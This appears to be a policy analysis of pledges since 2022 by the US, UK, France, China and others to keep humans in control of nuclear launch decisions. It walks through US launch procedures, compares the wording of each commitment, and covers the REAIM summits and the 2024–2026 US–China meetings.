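# Commitments to human control of nuclear launch decisions since 2022

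## How a nuclear launch is ordered and where software could take part

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Since 2022 all except Israel and North Korea have declared, in differing words, that humans will keep control over the use of these weapons, whatever artificial intelligence (AI) their armed forces adopt, according to the Arms Control Association's July 2026 factsheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Also according to the factsheet, the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions or on guidelines for using AI tools in nuclear operations. The scope of each commitment therefore depends largely on its wording. Judging that scope requires knowing the steps between a warning and a launch, who takes each step, and what software already does in the process.

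Those steps depend on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack, inform the president and carry launch orders. Each nuclear state has built its own system. Some leave the launch decision to one person, while others require at least two senior officials to decide together (Crawford 2026, *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*). The rest of this section describes the American system, about which a great deal is public.

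### Sole authority

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. The National Security Council adopted the rule in 1948, leaving the decision to the Chief Executive "when he considers such decision to be required", and the Pentagon restated it in a report to Congress in 2024. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history and critique for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the power largely to policy tradition and gives the president's constitutional role as commander in chief as its usual legal support, but the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, treats the power as inherent in that role.

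Either way, the president needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. The current leadership shows no wish to change this. In autumn 2025 senators asked Vice Admiral Richard Correll, then deputy commander of US Strategic Command (which is responsible for nuclear operations) and the nominee to lead it, whether the president should remain the sole authority for starting and ending nuclear use. He answered only "Yes" in the Senate Armed Services Committee's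 *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, sole presidential authority and the reforms around it were meant to stop rogue commanders, or mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers, from causing a launch that no president had authorised. For much of the Cold War, however, some commanders held predelegated authority, or advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The last formal case that Knight-Boyle found ended in 1992. Until then, the head of North American air defence could use low-yield weapons against an attack if repeated attempts to reach the civilian leadership had failed. Sole authority determines which human decides, but not how much that person must know first or what sort of system supplies the information.

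### From the sensor to the launch key

Much of the planning for a nuclear strike happens long before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, and the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions. Military planners then pick targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. This process produces a set of ready-made strike options. Strategic Command keeps them current, for instance by removing a Russian silo from a plan once Russia has dismantled it.

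If another country fires ballistic missiles, American satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, Strategic Command in Nebraska, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can pick up an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch and estimate where it will land. Infrared sensors and radars work on different physical principles, so comparing their data gives the warning teams more credible information than either source alone.

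Software already does much of this work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated in how they detect and track possible launches. A command-and-control system under US Space Command combines the sensor data, while Strategic Command remains responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system. Correll told the senators that adding "non-traditional sensors" was mission critical, because real-time data from a wider range of sources would make warnings more accurate. He did not mention AI in that answer, but more sources mean more machine sorting before any officer looks at the result.

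Officers at Strategic Command and NORAD then report the launch to their commanders, with an initial assessment of how confident they are that an attack is under way. Whether the president is told depends on that confidence, on any supporting intelligence and on whether the country is already in a crisis. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, describes a conference that brings in progressively more senior people. In a massive surprise attack, the officers would probably connect the president immediately. Agahi expects AI to improve how systems process, verify and present information, which would directly affect this stage. A program that rated the warning or filtered what reached the conference would be doing part of the officers' assessment.

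Once the president is on the line, the commander of Strategic Command would probably brief the strike options, and the defence secretary and the chairman would advise if asked. Any of them might be unreachable. If the discussion turns to using nuclear weapons, the officer running the Pentagon command centre opens a more formal "nuclear decision conference". The options are listed in the "black book", which is kept in the briefcase (the "football") that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too dense to use in a hurry, and a later aide compared the simplified list to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president can pick from the list, do nothing until the missiles land, or ask for a new option. Strategic Command can build a small strike plan during a crisis, with a hurried legal review, but a large one with hundreds of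 weapons and new objectives would take too long. Kehler says the command has spent decades trying to shorten this work. That makes it an obvious candidate for planning software, although he does not mention AI in this context.

The president makes the decision, and may have less than ten minutes to do so if missiles are on the way. To prove his identity, he reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This code does not itself launch any weapons. The command centre then turns his choice into an encrypted emergency action message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Sending it could take one minute.

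Crews check the message against a sealed card from a safe. On a submarine, four people reportedly have to take part in a launch. Land-based missiles are grouped in squadrons of fifty, each with five crews of two officers. Each crew enters the plan number into a launch computer, which targets the missiles (in peacetime they point at the open ocean), and at the set time the two officers turn their keys together. This counts as one vote, and two votes are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other six officers refuse. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. Computers already handle the codes and the targeting, but turning the keys requires what American defence law calls positive human action, a deliberate step by a person without which the order goes no further.

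The president can also start the process. The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes the president from cases where the president wakes the military. In the second kind, no missile is in the air and the command centre has time to ask questions and bring in advisers, which Kehler says he would expect officers to do. Warning sensors matter less in these cases, and ordinary intelligence about an adversary's plans matters far more.

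### Where AI is now

AI in the narrower sense of systems that learn from data seems to play a small part in American nuclear operations so far. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), that the subject was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The one nuclear use they named was the cybersecurity of NC3 networks. The Pentagon has focused on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and it used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in the recent campaign against Iran.

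That could change as the United States replaces its old NC3 equipment. Correll promised to explore "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" to keep the network working under any conditions, which doesn't rule any particular technology in or out. A limit on AI would have to take effect at the NC3 Enterprise Center, an office inside Strategic Command that writes the requirements and engineering standards for the next generation of systems. The armed services and defence agencies provide the equipment, and a Pentagon under secretary oversees resources and purchasing.

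The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026) gives a more alarmed account. Citing government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, it argues that AI is entering "left of launch" work, which means predicting when an adversary is about to fire and finding what to disable before it can. This is a critical magazine's reading of scattered evidence, and it presents the threat to nuclear stability as approaching, not present. It is also compatible with what Scharre and Depp describe. An AI system that analyses intelligence on missile movements may be outside NC3, and so outside any promise that covers only nuclear command systems, yet its output could reach the officers who judge whether a warning is real, or a president weighing a first strike.

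### In the loop, and in which part of it

Most discussion of human control over nuclear launches borrows its terms from the debate about autonomous weapons. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, quoted by the Arms Control Association, a human is in the loop if the weapon system must have "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets." With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, no person takes part. At the end of the launch sequence, missiles with a human in the loop wait for the key turn, while missiles with a human on the loop would fire at the set time unless an officer cancelled the launch.

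The definition fits the rest of the sequence badly. It describes a weapon and a target, but a nuclear launch is a long chain of sensing, judging, briefing, choosing and transmitting, with people and machines at several points. If software detected the launch, rated the threat, ranked the strike options and drafted the order, and the president then said yes, the 2012 test would be met because a human would have selected and authorised the strike. But everything the president knew would have come from the software, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt (automation bias).

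A pledge may protect human control over what information reaches the president and what gets filtered out, over the decision to launch, or over execution, which means authenticating the order, sending it, and turning the keys. A state could leave the decision entirely to its leader but automate the crews, removing the officers who might question a strange order. If it kept the crews but automated the warning, everyone in the chain could act in good faith on a false alarm.

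A president might order in advance that retaliation should follow automatically if sensors reported nuclear explosions on American soil. This would be predelegation to a machine. A human would, in a sense, have made the decision, but before any facts about an attack were available. A pledge that "humans decide" does not plainly exclude this arrangement unless the text also requires a decision at the time.

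### What form a commitment can take

Governments can make such a promise in a declared policy, a statute or a treaty, which differ in how firmly they bind. A declared policy is what a government says publicly about when and how it would use nuclear weapons, and it holds only as long as that government or its successor keeps to it. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. In the United States, it stays in force until Congress repeals or replaces it or it expires, though some clauses only state national policy and don't require anyone to do anything. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. According to Crawford, no existing treaty specifically mentions NC3. She thinks a new one is unlikely because states have become reluctant to make formal law on armed conflict, so she proposes a non-binding code of conduct instead.

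In January 2021, before the present commitments, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended the least demanding of these forms. The Commission, an advisory body set up by Congress, urged key states to affirm as their policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also urged the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and with China on how AI affects stability in a crisis. Read literally, "authorize" reserves the decision for people but allows machines to handle both the warning and the carrying out of the order. The first joint pledge by governments, in August 2022, used broader wording.

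## What the 2022 American, British and French pledges say

Britain, France and the United States made three written commitments to human control of nuclear launch decisions in 2022. The British defence ministry made the first in June, in a strategy for military AI. The three governments made the second together in July, in a paper for a treaty conference, and the Pentagon made the third in October, in its review of nuclear policy. The commitments are similarly worded but cover different parts of the launch sequence.

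### The three wordings

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy is mainly about getting AI into the armed forces faster, and it has long passages on data, suppliers and research. The nuclear pledge is a single sentence in a short section on deterrence. The ministry promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

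France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their joint pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper (NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70) for the Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). At this periodic meeting, the treaty's parties, including five nuclear-armed states, report on their conduct. The paper is dated 29 July, but some accounts date the pledge to August because the conference opened on 1 August. The three governments undertake to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" what they call "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The pledge is one of nine items in a list of measures to reduce nuclear risk, which the governments offered for the conference to endorse.

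The Nuclear Posture Review is the Pentagon's published statement of an administration's nuclear policy. The Biden administration released its version on 27 October 2022, in one document with the National Defense Strategy and the Missile Defense Review (Congressional Research Service, *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, 2022). The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* pledges that "in all cases" the United States will keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment".

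| Question | UK Ministry of Defence, June 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | US Department of Defense, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does it cover? | The British government's | All three governments', each for its own weapons | The United States', for decisions by its president |
| Which stages does it cover? | Control of the weapons in general, with no stages named | Informing and executing; it takes the decision for granted | Informing and executing; it names the president as the person who decides |
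| Does it cover ending nuclear use? | Only if "at all times" includes it | Only if decisions "concerning" employment include it | Yes, expressly |
| What does "critical" leave open? | The word does not appear | Which actions count, and who judges | Which actions count, and who judges |
| Does it define its terms? | No, though a companion paper defines AI | No | No |

### Going through the words

All three texts are declared policy, but they differ on which humans must have control. The joint paper's wording allows any human, whether an officer or a minister. The phrase "human political control" seems to mean control by elected leaders, which fits British practice. According to UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*, when Lord West of Spithead asked in Parliament about AI in nuclear command systems, the defence minister Lord Coaker replied that only the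 Prime Minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. Coaker also confirmed that AI research was continuing but declined to discuss command and control in any detail, so the public cannot tell which British systems the pledge affects.

The joint formula covers actions that inform a decision and actions that carry it out, but it never states that a human makes the decision. The governments presumably thought this too obvious to write down, and the word "sovereign" suggests it. American officials read the pledge that way. Paul Dean of the State Department's arms control bureau told reporters in May 2024, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI", and said that the United States had made this statement publicly with Britain and France, according to Nordot. The joint text covers more than Dean's paraphrase because it includes the steps before and after the decision,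 but it is less explicit about the decision itself. The Posture Review fills this gap by naming the president as the person who decides. A new commitment would be clearer if it listed all three stages.

The word "executing" matters most for automatic retaliation that a president has ordered in advance. A bare promise that humans decide does not plainly rule out such a system. The joint formula makes it much harder to defend, because nobody would take part in sending the order or turning the keys, and the governments promised human "involvement" in those acts as well as control over them. The American text is firmer still, because "in all cases" leaves no exception for a war in which the leadership is dead or out of reach. The British wording helps least, because a minister who had approved the system and could switch it off might claim to hold political control of it "at all times".

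Only the Posture Review expressly covers the end of nuclear use. Stopping requires a separate decision. A president would have to judge whether the other side had stopped too, and then get word to forces that still held weapons, perhaps over damaged communications. The joint paper's loose phrase "decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" could include a decision to stop, but a government could argue that it doesn't. The American wording applies to restraint as strictly as to attack, so a system that cancelled the remaining strikes by itself after detecting an apparent ceasefire would breach the pledge.

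The word "critical" gives governments the most room in the joint and American texts. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch before any person knows about it, and little could be more critical to informing a president. If detection doesn't count as a critical action, a government can exclude almost any step from the pledge by calling it routine. If it does count, then officers reviewing the result must be enough for "control and involvement", and the human role can be rather small. Neither document contains a test for what is critical or names anyone to apply one. The British sentence has no such qualifier, but it also doesn't name any specific steps.

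None of the three texts explains "control", "involvement" or "informing". The Pentagon put "in the loop" in quotation marks without explaining it, and its 2012 definition offers little guidance on a warning centre or a briefing. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement to be read alongside the strategy, defines AI as a family of technologies that may let machines perform tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. That definition doesn't clarify what the ministry means by human political control.

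The joint paper does not mention AI, and neither does the passage of the Posture Review that contains the pledge. This is probably an advantage. Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, told Kimball and Giacomo (2024), in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*, that there was no standard definition of AI in military use, and that states would need one before they could put AI into a binding treaty. A promise about what people will do needs no such definition. It applies to both neural networks and old rule-based programs, and a government can't escape it by arguing that its software isn't AI.

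### How far "informing" reaches

The simplest promise a state can make is that a human will decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed roughly that in 2021, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed something similar in November 2024. Such a promise still allows machines to handle warning of an attack, so a president could keep it while making a decision based only on a program's output.

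Adding "informing" extends the pledge to the people in the middle of the sequence. The officers at Strategic Command and NORAD who assess a warning plainly inform the president's decision, as do the commander who briefs the strike options and the planners who prepared them. A government that replaced the officers' assessment with a program's rating would still keep a pledge that covered only the decision, but it would break the joint pledge unless it could argue that the assessment wasn't critical.

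The word "informing" may also cover work done outside the nuclear command system. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed in 2023 that the five nuclear-armed NPT states keep a human in the loop "for command and control of nuclear weapons", which, taken literally, covers a set of systems. The pledges' phrase "all actions critical to informing" a decision instead describes a function, whichever office or network performs it. If an intelligence agency's AI forecast persuades a president to strike first, producing the forecast was surely critical to informing him, even if the agency sits outside nuclear command and control. This is only a reading of the words, and no government has publicly endorsed it. A drafter who wants to cover intelligence analysis should still prefer the functional wording and say explicitly that intelligence is included.

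Even with the word "informing", the pledges allow a program to sort the sensor data, rate the threat and rank the options, so long as people keep control and take part. They do not specify how much time an officer must have, what skills he needs, or whether he must be able to see any evidence other than the program's output. An officer with one screen and two minutes would count as involved. He may even have formal control, since he could reject the program's rating, but automation bias makes rejection unlikely.

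The governments dealt with part of this elsewhere in the same documents. In the joint paper, they say they maintain procedures to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". In the Posture Review, the Pentagon's pledge comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised use, after an assurance that robust and redundant sensors allow a deliberative process. The Pentagon expects time for full deliberation in "the most plausible scenarios". It also says American forces can absorb a first strike, so the country does not depend on launching while incoming missiles are in the air, though it keeps the ability to do so. These assurances add more to the pledge's credibility in a slow crisis than in a surprise attack. They also address only how much time the leader has, not how much the officers who brief him have.

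The officials behind the pledges expected AI to help inform decision-makers. The British ministry listed "better-informed decision-making" among the ways AI could make nuclear relations more stable. Alexandra Bell, the State Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear affairs, told diplomats in Geneva in July 2024 that AI could supply "high-quality information to decision makers". In the same speech, she called the joint pledge a clear red line (Bell (2024), in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*). She therefore probably did not understand the pledge as a ban on AI in warning and briefing.

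The formula requires human involvement but does not exclude machines. Press accounts have sometimes read it as a ban on AI, a limit these governments never accepted. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* described the same formula, which appeared in a 2023 American draft, as a call to keep AI from "having any involvement in nuclear weapons employment".

### Why the governments made the pledge

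The United States, Britain and France called their 2022 pledges "consistent with long-standing policy", and none of them named a plan for automation that it was giving up. This leaves open why they chose that year to write down a practice they said they already followed.

The joint paper's reasons have little to do with technology. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine and began to make nuclear threats. France, the United Kingdom and the United States presented their principles as a way of carrying out the January statement and called on Russia to return to it. The UK government's *Joint ministerial statement by the UK, US and France* (2022), published as the conference opened, describes the working paper in the same terms. The ministerial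 statement does not mention AI or human control of launches, so the ministers evidently did not consider human control the main point of their paper.

In the British strategy, the ministry worried that AI could encourage "machine-speed escalation" at a time when new threats to satellites, early-warning systems and computer networks were already complicating deterrence. Directly after its own pledge, it "strongly" encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar one.

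Bell gave the fullest official explanation two years later. She said the United States saw value in joint statements that "provide assurances regarding how States adopt these technologies" and considered it essential to draw a clear line on AI and automation. It had encouraged China and Russia to draw the same line. She also contrasted the three allies' record with that of "the other Nuclear Weapons States", meaning Russia and China.

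Bell was promoting the policy, and officials tend to remember decisions as more deliberate than they were. But her account fits the British ministry's appeal in June 2022, before the joint paper. The evidence suggests that the pledge was aimed largely at other countries, to reassure the treaty's non-nuclear members, show the allies in a better light than Russia, and give Moscow and Beijing wording they could adopt. That would also explain why the wording is general. A text meant for rivals to adopt cannot go far into one country's procedures, and a text that describes existing practice requires no change from the governments issuing it. By July 2024, Bell reported, the five nuclear-armed NPT states had not reached consensus on Sullivan's proposal, which also included crisis hotlines and notice of missile launches.

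### The formula in 2023 and 2024

Few state initiatives deal directly with AI in nuclear forces, according to SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, so the American government tried to include the pledge in a broader agreement on military AI. On 16 February 2023, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, the State Department unveiled a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. DefenseScoop and the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* both reported at the time that the draft contained the nuclear pledge. It was one of about a dozen recommended practices and repeated the joint paper's wording, except that "We will maintain" became "States should maintain". The three governments' promise about their own weapons thus became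 a recommendation to all states.

No other country publicly signed the draft. The United States then negotiated a revised final version, which has no nuclear clause. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it, and by April 2024 the total had reached 54.

The only detailed explanation of the deletion comes from Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He wrote in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) that many signatories were reluctant "to legitimize, in their view, nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them". A country that wants nuclear weapons abolished may not want to endorse a rule for using them. Depp does not say how he learned this. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) goes through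 the final text paragraph by paragraph without mentioning the deletion, although Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, had worked on the declaration. Depp's explanation is plausible, and the wording that states accepted the following year supports it.

The negotiators removed the nuclear clause but added guidance on automation bias, which bears on the weakness of "informing". According to Depp, the final text was the first to mention this bias. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and be less prone to automation bias. It also recommends rigorous testing throughout a system's life and oversight by senior officials where the consequences of failure are high. In Steene and Jenks's commentary, "military AI capabilities" include decision-support systems and the combining of sensor data, with no exception for nuclear forces. An endorsing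 state that put AI into its early-warning centre would therefore have accepted guidelines on how well the officers there should understand it, but no requirement to keep officers there. The declaration is not legally binding, and Steene and Jenks stress that it adds no obligations under international law.

The joint paper's wording on nuclear weapons reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The endorsing states say it is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" for the same critical actions, and add the phrase "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" (REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024)). The added phrase addresses the objection Depp had described, because it lets a state support human control of nuclear weapons without appearing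 to accept that the weapons are permanent.

The Blueprint made the pledge acceptable to more states by requiring less of each. In the joint paper, three named governments say what they will do. The Blueprint only "invites" states, companies, universities and others to stress that human control is crucial, and it doesn't name anyone who must maintain that control. The invitation appears in the second half of a paragraph about the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Most endorsers have no nuclear weapons, so they give up nothing by endorsing it, and their support matters mainly as a sign of what they expect from nuclear-armed states.

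Sixty-one of the more than ninety states represented supported the Blueprint, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The Arms Control Association lists four nuclear-armed states among them: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Pakistan was the main gain, because six months earlier Depp had named it as a nuclear power that had made no statement on human control. China did not support the Blueprint, although it had endorsed a more modest "call to action" at the Hague summit, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. This does not show that China objected to the nuclear clause, since the Blueprint has twenty paragraphs on many subjects and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons with Biden two months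 later.

The United States is not among the 45 states listed as endorsers of the next summit's outcome document, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), though Britain, France and Pakistan are. Yet the Trump administration restated the American pledge in May 2026, in its national report for that year's NPT Review Conference.

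## What China, Russia and other nuclear states have affirmed

By the autumn of 2024, American officials had spent more than a year urging China and Russia to match the allied pledge, without success. That November, China agreed to a single sentence affirming human control of nuclear launch decisions. Russia, India and Pakistan have since made statements of their own, but their commitments differ considerably.

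### The Lima affirmation

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and each government published its own summary of the meeting. According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed together "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their commitment is limited to that one sentence, which appears in a paragraph on AI, just before a call to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", but doesn't itself mention AI.

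China's readout had an equivalent line, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, but it came in the last sentence of the main body. Much of the text before it was negative. Xi warned the Americans that saying one thing and doing another would damage their image and undermine trust, and he listed four "red lines", beginning with Taiwan. The American readout largely repeated the previous year's, and the nuclear sentence was its one notable addition. Washington thus gave the affirmation much more prominence than Beijing did, presenting it as an achievement. The two governments issued no joint document, so each can hold the other only to the other's own readout.

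Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters the same day that the two countries had made this statement for the first time and called it "a good place to start", according to the White House transcript. Asked how imminent the danger was, he said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about the longer-term risk that two major nuclear powers with strong AI capabilities could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in this field. On his account, the statement was valuable mostly because China had agreed to it, since neither side had to give anything up.

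The affirmation covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country could automate both warning and execution without departing from the text. The leaders did not specify which human must decide, or when, which leaves room for automatic retaliation ordered in advance. Affirming a "need" is also weaker than the "We will maintain" of the 2022 joint working paper. The Lima sentence is better in one respect, though, because it explicitly puts the decision itself under human control, which the three allies had taken for granted in their paper.

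The readout contains no definitions and schedules no further talks on the subject. Sullivan told reporters he was "not projecting that there will be further steps", and that China would decide whether to take any. Asked whether he had assurances that Donald Trump would implement the agreement, he answered "No, obviously not".

### Why China had held back

Little is public about the negotiation. A reporter noted that China had declined to sign the Seoul text on military AI two months earlier and asked Sullivan what had changed in Beijing. He said he couldn't speak to China's decision-making. Asked later whether China's position had moved, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." Biden and Xi had met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, so the two sides reached the agreement at some point in the following year. The Lowy Institute mentions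 earlier reports that the United States had been pushing a reluctant China, but does not explain the reluctance.

China objects to nuclear arms talks with Washington and Moscow because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. This could justify refusing limits on warheads, but it is a poor reason not to promise human control of launch decisions, since that promise would not require China to give up any weapons.

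The wording is a more promising clue to why China agreed in Lima. Sullivan's 2023 proposal to the five nuclear-armed NPT states covered command and control as a whole, and the Seoul text extended to informing and executing a decision. China accepted neither, but later accepted the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision itself. Chinese officials may have objected to the broader scope, which might have invited questions about their warning systems. They may equally have disliked other parts of the Seoul text or preferred to deal directly with Washington. The evidence is too thin to choose between these explanations, but a negotiator hoping to add "informing" to the Lima sentence should still expect resistance.

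### Washington, September 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and AI was on the agenda from the start. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks then planned for the autumn as the two countries' first on AI under the Trump administration.

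Expectations for the September meeting were low. Trump posted beforehand that "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*. Xi called for AI development that is "always under human control" in public remarks at the White House on 24 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the administration's relations with China, had met his Chinese counterpart earlier that week to discuss a regular dialogue and a way for each country to notify the other of problems.

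The governments announced both afterwards. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for SI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese State Council's version, which is nearly identical but uses "AI" throughout. So the two governments did not settle on a shared name or definition for the technology, which would complicate any later text that limits what "SI" may do.

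Neither announcement mentions nuclear weapons in connection with AI, and the Chinese-language readout of the talks, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), doesn't either. Xi's key phrase in the readout is 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控, roughly "maintain human management and control of AI technology".

The Lima affirmation concerned human control of a decision about nuclear weapons, whatever technology lay behind it, while the September language from Washington concerned human control of AI, whatever its use. A government could keep its AI models under human control in Xi's sense by licensing, testing and supervising them strictly, and still use one to rate incoming missile warnings. The September language also would not cover an older automatic launch system that contains no AI.

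The incident channel could still help reduce nuclear risk, for instance if a malfunctioning program caused alarming military activity that one side needed to explain. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted a hotline before the summit and told the Los Angeles Times that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

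### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said the two sides agree that neither should start a "major military operation" unless a person takes part.

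A nuclear strike is a major military action, so on an ordinary reading Bessent's words include it. But he did not name nuclear weapons when he described the agreement on AI. In Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), he raises them separately, reporting a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons.

His wording is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers conventional operations, but it gives humans a weaker role. Humans were to control the decision under the Lima sentence, whereas in Bessent's version SI makes military decisions and humans are "involved" in them. An officer who watches a screen and can cancel an attack is involved, but is on the loop rather than in it. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, paraphrased the agreement as humans making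 "the final military decisions", which would be a much firmer rule than the one Bessent described.

Official accounts give Bessent little support on the military point. In the Chinese readout, as relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but there is no military clause. The American government had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared shortly after the meeting.

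Trump's own description was looser than Bessent's. He told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimal guardrails on AI would be a good thing but, when asked what "minimal" meant, said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. On 20 November he announced at the White House that the two of them would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

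| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Does either tie human control to nuclear weapons? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | An equivalent line | Yes, both | Separate readouts |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel on "super intelligence" | The same, for "AI"; Xi also urges human control of the technology | No | Separate official announcements |
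| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No autonomy for SI in "major military actions" | AI should always remain under human control | No | A cabinet member's interview and a Chinese readout |

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did agree on one common text in Shenzhen. They met later the same day, and their governments published near-identical versions of a joint declaration (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). It has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear weapons. The last repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or human control of launches.

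The joint text therefore covers nuclear weapons but not AI, and the only account of an agreement on military AI does not mention nuclear weapons. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have published or signed a text on military AI from this meeting. Citing Shenzhen as a nuclear commitment relies on a reasonable inference from a treasury secretary's television interview.

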